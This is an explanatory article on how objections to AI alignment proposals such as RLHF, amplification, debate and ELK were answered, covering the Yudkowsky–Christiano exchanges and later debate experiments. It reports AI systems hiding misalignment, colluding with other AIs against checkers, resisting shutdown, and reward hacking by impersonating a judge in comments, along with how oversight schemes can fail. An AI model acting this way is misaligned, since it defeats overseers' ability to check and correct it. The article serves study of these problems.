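# What happens to published objections to AI alignment proposals

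## Alignment proposals and the ways an objection to one can end

An alignment proposal describes a method for making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers propose such methods because developers train AI systems largely by rewarding a high score on some measure, and it is hard to write down a measure that captures what people want. A system trained long enough on an approximate measure may raise its score without doing what people want. Researchers have published many proposals for solving this problem. They have also published reasons why each might fail, sometimes including their own.

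*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) sets out four conditions that a proposal has to meet. A system that faithfully pursued the training objective would have to behave in ways people like (outer alignment). Training has to produce a system that pursues that objective rather than another goal that happened to score well during training (inner alignment). A team with a reasonable lead over its rivals has to be able to use the method without losing that lead, and the finished system has to be good enough for the work people want from advanced AI. Hubinger included the last two conditions because a plan to build nothing would be safe but useless. Most objections amount to a public argument that a proposal fails one of these conditions.

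### Five approaches

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's ability to recognise good behaviour that they could not specify or perform themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of a system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which clip was better. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each clip a total score r and puts the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 at exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), so equal scores mean even odds and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance of being preferred. The system then trains to maximise the predicted score. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and developers of language models later used the same method on pairs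 of written answers. The aim is a system that does what its raters prefer, so it depends on what raters can see and on how well the reward model predicts their choices.

Scalable oversight methods let people supervise tasks that are too big or too complex for any rater to judge. Iterated amplification is an early one. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed that a person split a hard question into easier ones, give those to copies of the current model, and combine the answers. The model is then trained to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next, harder round. If all goes well, the final model approximates the judgement of an enormous team of copies of that person, and its goals come from how people chose to split questions and combine answers. The 2018 experiments tested the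 training loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-coded program instead of a human to split the questions.

In debate, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described it in *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a weaker human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system is trained to win. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only this last point, not every fact about both places. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, honesty is the winning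 strategy, and the verdicts can train a system on questions the judge could never have answered alone. The paper draws an analogy with complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks single answers can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfectly played debate, the same judge can handle problems in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a stricter form of the intended guarantee, which is that the answering system gets almost all questions right at every equilibrium of the game. One threat to this guarantee is obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find efficiently.

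Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem, and the ELK proposals are attempts to solve it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and it carries out a plan whose predicted footage people would rate well. Footage of a fake diamond can look just as good as footage of the real one. But a model that correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, and ELK is the problem of training it to report such things truthfully. This is hard because two different reporters pass the same training, since they agree on every case that people can check. One translates the model's own picture of events into human terms, and the other works out what a human viewer would believe.

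Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and computations. Researchers divide the network into components, form a hypothesis about the role of each, and test it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) judges success by whether knowing the mechanism lets someone predict what the network will do, control it or improve it. For safety, that would mean finding the computations behind dangerous behaviour, editing them, and predicting how a model will act in untested situations. Hubinger's overview pairs "transparency tools" with a training method, because inspection alone does not give a system its goals, and uses the tools to catch a bad model before release. A 2023 critique disputed almost all of the ways interpretability might make AI safer, though it did not reject every use.

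### Where objections appear

Researchers rarely publish objections to alignment proposals in journals. They post them as preprints on arXiv, an open repository of papers, present them at machine-learning conferences, or publish them on AI laboratories' blogs and two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 for specialists. According to its 2021 guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, between 50 and 100 members could post and comment there without review. Anyone else's submission appeared on LessWrong immediately but waited up to three days for a decision on whether it could appear on the Alignment Forum. The guide compares readers' votes to peer review.

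A critic on a forum can write directly beneath the proposal on the day it appears, and the proposer can answer within the hour. The exchange may run to dozens of comments and stop with the objection only partly conceded. At a journal, criticism goes through an editor, who can ask the original authors to respond and can attach a correction to the paper or retract it. Conferences publish much of the field's refereed work, but most have no equivalent process, and authors alone decide whether to correct or withdraw a flawed paper. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this gap and calls for a conference track devoted to refutations and critiques. ICLR allows public comments on submissions, but these have little visibility and no independent expert checks them.

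Schaeffer and colleagues give an example from RLHF. In 2020 a group at OpenAI published a formula for how far a model's output shifts when one draws several answers and keeps the best-scoring one. Later studies used it to examine what happens when a system is optimized too strongly against its reward model. Other researchers then showed that the formula, presented as exact, was only a loose upper bound. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, nobody had checked whether this correction changes the results of the studies that used the formula.

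arXiv's computer science section has meanwhile stopped taking position papers and review articles until a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review, which makes forums and blogs the quicker outlet for a critic with an argument and no new experiment. A journal for the field may come to fill part of the gap. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, announced one whose reviewers would write a public summary of each accepted paper, caveats included, and Irving, the first author of the debate paper, is on its advisory board. For most of the objections published so far, though, no editor ever asked for an answer. An answer, where there is one, may sit in a comment thread, in the related-work section of a paper two years later, or in a change to the method that nobody announced.

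### Five outcomes

Suppose a laboratory proposes to keep a chatbot truthful by having a second model grade every answer, and a critic objects that two models trained on the same text will make the same mistakes. The dispute could end in five ways.

An objection is *rebutted* when someone shows it to be wrong. For example, the laboratory might test both models on questions with known answers and find that they err on the same questions no more often than chance would predict.

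*Repaired* means the objection was right and the proposal's supporters changed the proposal so that the objection no longer applies, or applies to fewer cases. For example, the errors do coincide, so the laboratory brings in a grader trained on different text, and the errors then overlap in only a few subjects.

An objection is *absorbed* when researchers accept it as a limitation or a research problem but keep using the proposal. For example, the laboratory adds a paragraph about shared mistakes to its next paper, two doctoral students begin to measure them, and the laboratory keeps using the grader.

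*Ignored* means the proposal's defenders neither replied publicly nor changed the work because of the objection. Here too, the grader stays in use, but its makers never mention the critic's point. An ignored objection may be right or wrong.

*Fatal* means that researchers dropped the proposal because of the objection. The laboratory retires the grader and gives shared mistakes as the reason.

A dispute can end in two of these ways at once. A partial repair often leaves problems that everyone agrees to live with, so part of the objection has led to a repair and the field has absorbed the rest.

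An outcome can also change over time. The invented laboratory's test might clear the small models of one year but fail on the larger models of the next, and the rebuttal would no longer hold. ELK is a real example of a position that changed. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues saw little reason yet to think that they were stuck, and they hoped to make significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. The worry about the two indistinguishable reporters, a research problem in 2021, is now a theorem for that class of strategies, but the theorem does not cover methods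 that also use evidence from inside the model.

The verdict that an objection was fatal needs the most caution, because anyone can take up an abandoned idea again. A few years without new work are little evidence that a proposal is dead. Papers on the 2018 debate game were still appearing in November 2026, when *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) offered a formal analysis of the players' incentives, which, according to the paper, the original had left out.

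### Three tests

A reply answers an objection only if it addresses the step in the argument that would undermine the proposal. Defenders often respond to a related point instead. If the invented laboratory replies that its grader is right 95% of the time, it has not addressed whether the chatbot makes the same mistakes as the grader in the remaining 5%, so the objection is still unanswered. The defender need not be the original author, and a forum comment counts as much as a paper.

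A published proposal and what developers do in practice can change independently. Theorists may publish a corrected version that no laboratory adopts, and a laboratory may change its training without publishing anything. A new sentence in the limitations section, with the method unchanged, suggests absorption. Repair requires a change to the method itself and some reason to think that the objection has less force against the new version.

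When researchers change course after a published objection, the best evidence of why is usually whether they credit the objection or their own results in writing. This evidence is imperfect, since authors may thank a critic out of courtesy or leave out one who annoyed them. Dates alone cannot show that the objection was the cause, since a method that fades in the year after a critique may have faded because its experiments disappointed or a cheaper method appeared. Proposers have also often seen the weakness before any critic wrote about it. Christiano and colleagues stated in the amplification paper that their experiments did not "shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", and Irving and colleagues devoted a section of the debate paper to reasons for pessimism. When researchers abandon a method over a weakness they had listed themselves, a critic who made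 the same point in the meantime has only a weak claim to have stopped them.

If the question of credit is applied strictly, the outcome of a correct objection can still be "ignored". This happens when a proposal fails for exactly the reason a critic gave, but its authors learn of the failure from their own experiments and never respond to the critic.

Well-known objections are also a skewed sample. A response from a prominent researcher makes an objection better known, and an objection that drew no response tends to be forgotten. *An alignment journal features and policies*, a 2026 plan for the new journal, describes the feedback on preprints and forum posts as "often lacking deep expert review for anything but the very most popular work". Defenders have therefore probably answered a larger share of the famous objections than of objections in general, so counting famous cases is not a reliable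 way to estimate how often critics get a response. Some criticism is never written up as a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard rival only in a comparison where the rival was badly tuned. The researcher posted the finding on Twitter but didn't write a paper, believing that the research community would not value one.

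## Yudkowsky and Soares against whole research programmes, 2018 and 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have objected to whole alignment research programmes, whereas most critics object to one step of one proposal. In 2018 Yudkowsky argued that iterated amplification could not work as Paul Christiano had described it, and in 2022 he and Soares each published a critique of nearly every plan in the field.

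### Iterated amplification, step by step

Each round of iterated amplification has two steps. In the first step, amplification, a person, H, splits a hard question into parts, gives them to many copies of a weak AI assistant, A₀, that people have reason to trust, and combines the answers. Asked whether a company should build a factory in a certain town, H might have one copy look into the labour supply, another into flood risk, and a third into anything H forgot. In the second step, distillation, developers train a new assistant, A₁, to give the combined answer directly, and H works with copies of A₁ in the next round. In symbols, Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

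Christiano modelled this on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo chooses better moves by searching through possible continuations than its neural network does at a glance. The network learns to predict those choices, and the next search starts from the stronger network. But amplification has no equivalent of the score at the end of a Go game, and relies only on the judgement of H and the assistants.

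The argument for safety is by induction. If the first assistant, A₀, is aligned, if a person helped by aligned assistants forms an aligned team, and if distillation copies the team without adding new goals, then every later assistant is aligned too. Yudkowsky disputed the claims about teams and copying.

### The 2018 exchange

Yudkowsky published his critique with Christiano's answers printed between the paragraphs, so readers got the objections and the replies together.

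Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system made of good parts might not itself be good. Christiano had described the undistilled system as a huge number of people who each work for one day and pass messages, none of whom understands the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, after philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese replies by following written rules. The room as a whole handles Chinese, but the person inside could not use it to order a meal they like. Similarly, workers who can each learn algebra in a day might together invent an advanced method for training neural networks that none of them understands. Their good intentions would then not protect anyone, because no worker could tell whether the system was using the method well or badly.

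Christiano answered that he had never relied on the premise that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He argued that a system becomes misaligned because some process inside it optimises hard for the wrong thing. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add ability without adding one, and repeat. He granted that well-meaning agents could still start harmful optimisation together, and that amplification fails if ability can't be raised without it. This reply addresses the step that Yudkowsky attacked, but it replaces a false premise with an unproven one. Christiano thought the disagreement depended on whether intellectual work can be divided into small pieces, and he suggested running experiments on simple tasks for which the two of them expected different results.

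Yudkowsky also doubted that repetition would keep adding ability. A Go network that picks better moves when it runs for longer may stop improving after a while, and training it on its own longer runs will not improve it further without a score from real games. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than a person with unlimited time to think, but he did not consider this a strong objection because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky said he would trust a civilisation of long-lived Christianos to do good things, but he wasn't sure that a crowd of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

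A further objection was that an imperfect imitation of a person may have different virtues and faults from the original. How much this matters depends on the kind of imperfection. A copy of Christiano that is only a little less clever would be safe enough. A copy that merely passes human inspection could do anything a human inspector would miss, such as writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also secretly transmits phone signals. Errors may also compound, because amplification makes copies of teams of copies. If, for illustration, each round independently had a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through 100 rounds would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Yudkowsky also argued that an AI able to imitate people perfectly would already be a superintelligence that somebody had to align first.

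Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was not counting on it. He hoped that imperfect copies would fail by being incompetent rather than by working towards harmful ends, and he named two further lines of research meant to ensure this. In the first, "informed oversight", a smarter overseer with some view of the weaker system's reasoning would detect harmful side effects. The second would develop techniques for finding the situations in which a system behaves worst. Both problems were unsolved, and Christiano said that if someone convinced him either was impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

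In an earlier conversation, Christiano had suggested training a million different predictors and using disagreements among them to expose the dishonest ones. Yudkowsky pointed out that this implied a millionfold slowdown. Christiano conceded that even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly too much, and said he had since become pessimistic about that technique and more hopeful about inspecting a system's internals.

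Christiano called the objections legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, but he thought rival approaches faced most of the same problems, and he carried on with the programme. Yudkowsky continued to recommend that donors give Christiano as much money as he could use.

### Testing whether thinking divides into pieces

The toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues had left open whether people can split real questions. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied this under the name "factored cognition", asking whether a group can do complex intellectual work if each member sees only a small part of it. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) explained that Ought ran these experiments with human participants and no machine learning, to learn whether amplification, debate and related approaches are viable.

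Ought (2020) described an experiment in which an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, at least 90% confident that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert supported the claim with a few subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review then saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges rated every step, and the group accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and drew on 2,722 judgements.

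Judges who saw only the bare claims did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were correct. But Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, to get the best result. Under another reasonable rule, 59% of the verdicts were correct, and only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges did nearly as well, at 65%, when they saw just the main claim and its quotations, without subclaims. The results could not show whether the extra layer of subclaims made a real difference, and amplification depends on extra layers helping.

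The mistakes are more relevant to Yudkowsky's objection than the totals are. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world, when the reviewer was in fact glad to see its artistic treatment of history spread. The subclaims looked convincing, judges missed the gap between them and the main claim, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. Better rules might fix that kind of misjudged step. Six of the twelve true claims that the group wrongly rejected under the second rule are closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because their evidence was indirect or ambiguous and hard to fit into a small argument. For instance, a paragraph about a film's put-upon heroine could show that the reviewer liked the film even though no single sentence in it did.

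Ought concluded that the method can tell some good arguments from bad ones but is brittle even for arguments of one to five steps, because judges disagreed so much. Its researchers expected larger arguments and freer rebuttals to help, and hoped eventually to work with five layers and whole collections of books. The researcher Wei Dai later asked under Evans's post whether this had been the final update, since the results did not seem very conclusive and no more had followed, but nobody answered. Ought went on to build Elicit, a research assistant for scientific literature, which became a separate company in 2023.

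By then Christiano had turned to ELK at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, noted that most known ways of training an AI to answer questions beyond human ability "seem to consistently top out" at questions that people could answer with a lot more computing power, and that this "does not always seem good enough". The description fits amplification, and he had accepted the same limit in 2018 without much worry. Meanwhile, obfuscated arguments had proved to be a problem for amplification as well as for debate. By 2026 amplification was used mainly as part of other scalable oversight methods, which still split hard judgements into easier ones. Christiano doesn't attribute the change of direction to Yudkowsky's critique in his reply, so there is little basis for calling the critique fatal.

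### Yudkowsky's list, June 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of more than forty reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. MIRI's edition of the list is titled *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that did its job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought the field was not on course to manage even that. Christiano's reply, published the same month, opens with nineteen points of agreement, including that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity and that no current plan is especially likely to work without major changes.

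In claim 3, Yudkowsky argues that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". They can learn from mistakes with weak systems, but a mistake with a system able to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. Christiano agreed, but accused Yudkowsky of sliding from there to the much stronger claim that earlier failures teach nothing about alignment. He expected researchers to learn a lot from small models of alignment failures and from standards of interpretability that they cannot yet meet. The charge is unfair to claim 3 itself, which allows that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. The two really disagreed about whether that information would still hold for stronger ones.

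Claim 13 gives one reason why it might not. An AI may learn to look more aligned than it is, but only once it is capable enough to see the advantage. If this problem appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, about half of them will show up only after AIs have started hiding them. Christiano replied that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. If they solve it, they can study the remaining problems openly, and if they don't, the failure is fatal regardless of the rest. This reply works if the remaining problems arrive slowly enough to study. Yudkowsky expected a rapid jump in ability to bring many at once (claim 15), but Christiano thought such a jump unlikely.

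Claim 30 is about checking an AI's work. Yudkowsky believed that safety requires a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. As a rough guide to the size of the task, he named destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He argued that an AI able to plan a pivotal act would know things about the world that people do not, so they could not work out all the consequences of its plan. If they could, the AI would be too weak to be useful. Christiano rejected the idea of pivotal acts, since aligned AIs could reduce the danger gradually, for example by speeding up alignment research. He also thought checking is "much, much easier" than inventing in virtually every field of research and development. The experience behind that view comes mostly from fields where inventors are not trying to fool the people who check their work, whereas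 Yudkowsky was concerned about an AI that might try to.

In claim 35, Yudkowsky argued that setting AIs to check one another will stop working once they can reason about each other's code, because a designer AI could then promise half the universe to any checker that lets its design through. Christiano thought early AIs would be too messy to reason about one another like this. His more important objection was that realistic schemes do not depend on what the AIs want, because training can select for systems that raise compelling objections to other systems' proposals. He added that he might be misreading the claim, and that Yudkowsky might have had weaker schemes in mind.

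### Soares and the sharp left turn, July 2022

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) examined how more than a dozen research agendas would handle a single event, which he called the sharp left turn. He expected that at some point an AI's abilities would begin to carry over to almost every field at once, while its alignment would not. His model was human evolution, which selected people strictly for leaving descendants, yet they invented contraception once their intelligence took off. Soares judged that at least nine of the approaches either assumed the problem away or hoped to avoid it, and he expected it to prove fatal because it was not being tackled.

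Soares wrote many of his criticisms as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and he warned that he had checked few of them with the real people. Some of those researchers replied that he had misunderstood their work. A co-author on the "truthful AI" paper explained that it had never offered truthfulness as a way to avoid the hard parts of alignment, and that its appendix predicted many of the same difficulties. Stuart Armstrong wrote that Soares had focused on a minor feature of his work, and apologised for having again failed to explain that work.

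Christiano gave the fullest reply, defending ELK against two worries Soares had raised. The first was that new abilities might come from somewhere other than training, as most human knowledge comes from culture rather than genes, so developers could not correct them through training. The second was that the AI's concepts might suddenly become unintelligible to the reporter, the part trained to say what the AI knows. Christiano listed four ways abilities could arise outside ordinary training, including a search that runs inside the model and an AI that redesigns its own methods of thinking. He found real problems in some of them but nothing that ruled ELK out. For example, he thought an AI that was still aligned when it began to redesign its own thinking would try to keep the new methods aligned. He asked Soares to describe a particular computation that the reporter would fail to follow, and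 said that without one the argument was too vague to use.

This led to a rare change of mind in the thread. John Wentworth, whose own agenda was among the few Soares thought were aimed at the real problem, objected that describing the problem concretely may be the hardest part of it, in which case Christiano's method would miss it. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant a specific story of how a system fails, not a formal definition, and that such stories already covered the main known weaknesses of existing methods. Wentworth answered, "I basically buy it." They now agreed on how to look for problems, but had not settled whether a sharp left turn would happen.

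Rohin Shah admitted that his preferred methods would not help much if the sharp left turn happened, but he did not expect it to and had found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky did. Richard Ngo gave their view a probability of perhaps 20% and called for more work on the possibility that the problem is hard. These are serious answers, but they did not rebut the objection, because nobody showed that the sharp left turn will not happen.

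### Why the exchanges rarely ended in agreement

The 2022 exchange followed a long series of written conversations that MIRI organised in late 2021 between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him. Shah and Yudkowsky wrote the last of them. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) traced the dispute to three questions: how fast AI will improve, whether anyone can align systems built with roughly today's methods, and what sort of argument should count.

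The disagreement about speed affects nearly all the others, because each side's answers to the numbered claims mostly follow from how it expects AI abilities to grow. If they grow smoothly, each new AI is only slightly stronger than one that people already trust, and the older AI can help to supervise it. Christiano expected smooth growth and argued that no foreseeable training method requires a big jump. If abilities do jump, people can rely on little of what they learned beforehand.

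The two sides never agreed on a test that might have settled their dispute. In an earlier discussion on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, Yudkowsky had worried about whether their difference would be "testable before the mission-critical stage". Ought's experiment, the closest to the test that Christiano had proposed in 2018, was too inconclusive to change anyone's mind. In 2022, Christiano offered to make predictions on any question that Yudkowsky thought relevant. Soares complained that people expected to change their minds later if language models proved oddly hard to teach ethics, although his theory predicted no such early sign. A theory that predicts few early signs may still be true, but years of well-behaved models will not persuade the people who hold it to abandon it, and others have little reason to adopt it in the meantime.

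Yudkowsky and Christiano also drew different conclusions from the same facts. In claim 23, Yudkowsky argued that it is unnatural for a goal-directed AI to let people shut it down, and mentioned that MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would. Christiano thought one small institute's failure was weak evidence, given how little effort anyone had spent on the problem. He also complained that Yudkowsky tended to treat a flaw in one version of an idea as a flaw in every version researchers might later develop. Some of their disagreement came from misunderstanding, as with truthful AI, but clearing it up did not bring their forecasts closer together.

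By the end of 2026, the two sides had moved closer on how great the danger was, but not on its cause. Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Christiano had put the risk at about 10% years earlier in an AI Impacts interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His reason was that training teaches models to game their grading, which can happen without a sharp left turn.

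## The objection that debate rewards persuasion rather than truth

Debate trains AI systems to win over a judge. If confident or flattering arguments sway judges more than sound ones, debate will produce persuasive systems instead of honest ones. Irving and colleagues raised this objection to their own proposal in 2018. They worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. A debate follows a single line of argument, so an honest debater may lose if the judge rejects a premise that both debaters know to be true.

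"AI safety via debate" answers this objection by claiming that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Debate depends on this claim, and the paper says that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. The paper expects debate to work once judges are good enough. If ordinary people fall short, it suggests taking a majority vote, giving better judges more weight, training judges, or keeping to questions that people judge well.

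Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, without using language. Two programs saw a digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one by taking turns revealing pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. But the dishonest one could not fake pixels, and Irving and colleagues warned that debate fails if debaters can lie about the evidence they reveal.

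### Reading tests with a hidden text

The first tests of debate in ordinary language did not support it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write one convincing case for the right answer to a question about it and another for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help judges, who had not read the whole text, choose between the two answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, a follow-up the same year, added rebuttals from each side, and judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

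Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result on the same kind of question by letting the debaters, but not the judge, read a text. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, because otherwise a judge could score well just by agreeing. Consultancy became the standard baseline because it resembles the ordinary situation of a person, such as an RLHF rater, deciding whether to believe one AI system. Human judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) recount in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent has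 a strong incentive to bring that evidence up. The advantage appeared with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 as the debater.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then got debate to work with language models as debaters, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debates helped both human judges and weaker language models acting as judges. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. This was the best evidence yet against the objection, which predicts that more persuasive debaters will mislead judges more often.

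Part of debate's benefit comes from hearing two sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate reading questions and compared the results with double consultancy, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. On easy questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one adviser, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate, so the exchange added almost nothing. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so the exchange accounted for 3.7 of the 9 percentage points that debate gained over a single adviser.

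### Why hiding the text flatters debate

In all these successes the debaters had read something the judge had not. Irving and colleagues recommended such tests in 2018, when no AI system could out-think a human judge on most tasks. They proposed replacing a debater that "thinks better" with one that "knows more". A judge who lacks the text can learn a lot from a well-chosen quotation without getting any better at following arguments. That kind of help is not enough for a judge who has all the evidence but still can't tell whether a proof is valid. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage, and infer that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than checking it better.

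*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. When the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

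The baseline can also make debate look better than it is. An adviser who has to defend an answer it would never have given is a poor source of advice, so it is easier for debate to beat than an adviser who argues for its own answer.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. A stronger model solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In their consultancy baseline, the solver defended its own answer. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a program can check. Their measure, macro-F1, averages a judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores low.

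Debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, although one of those gains fell to 7 points under a simpler prompt. In these three pairs, the judge approved a wrong solution 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critics were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what they said. Debate had no effect in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge often summarised the criticism without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the idea that judges have to be good enough for debate to help. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by the same researchers that added mathematics problems, reported that debate helps only above a certain level of judge ability. In the original experiments, rebuttals made no measurable difference,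 and almost all the benefit came from one independent critique.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested belief bias directly in five experiments with 507 people. The experiments covered little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic airliners, and about half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. In the debate group, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while in a group given consultancy instead it changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is real but modest, since the group started below the 50% that guessing would score.

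Voting helped more, as Irving and colleagues had hoped. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves brought no further improvement.

Results for AI judges were mixed. When no beliefs were planted in the judges in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this last drop could be chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate is better at giving judges information they lack than at changing beliefs they already hold.

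### Rhetoric, and training to win

A debater can also try to win through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a known bias, for example by adding length or jargon, while the facts of the story stayed the same. This moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The true effect of such styles may be smaller, because the researchers kept only debates that had already swayed at least one of six language models. Training would also teach the styles to both sides, whereas only one side used them in each of these debates, so the effects might partly cancel. Speaking order mattered more than style,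 as judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Developers can balance the order across debates, but an effect that large shows how much human verdicts depend on things unrelated to truth.

The objection concerns debaters that learn rhetoric because they are rewarded for it, and none of these debaters had been trained that way. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They used the known correct answers only to measure progress. In the baseline, the model earned its reward by convincing the judge without facing an opponent. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution.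 Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% for the baseline, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The sustained accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in a much smaller test of ten coding questions, reported in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*. Choosing the answer the judge rated highest out of up to 20 made accuracy worse, and adding a critic prevented this.

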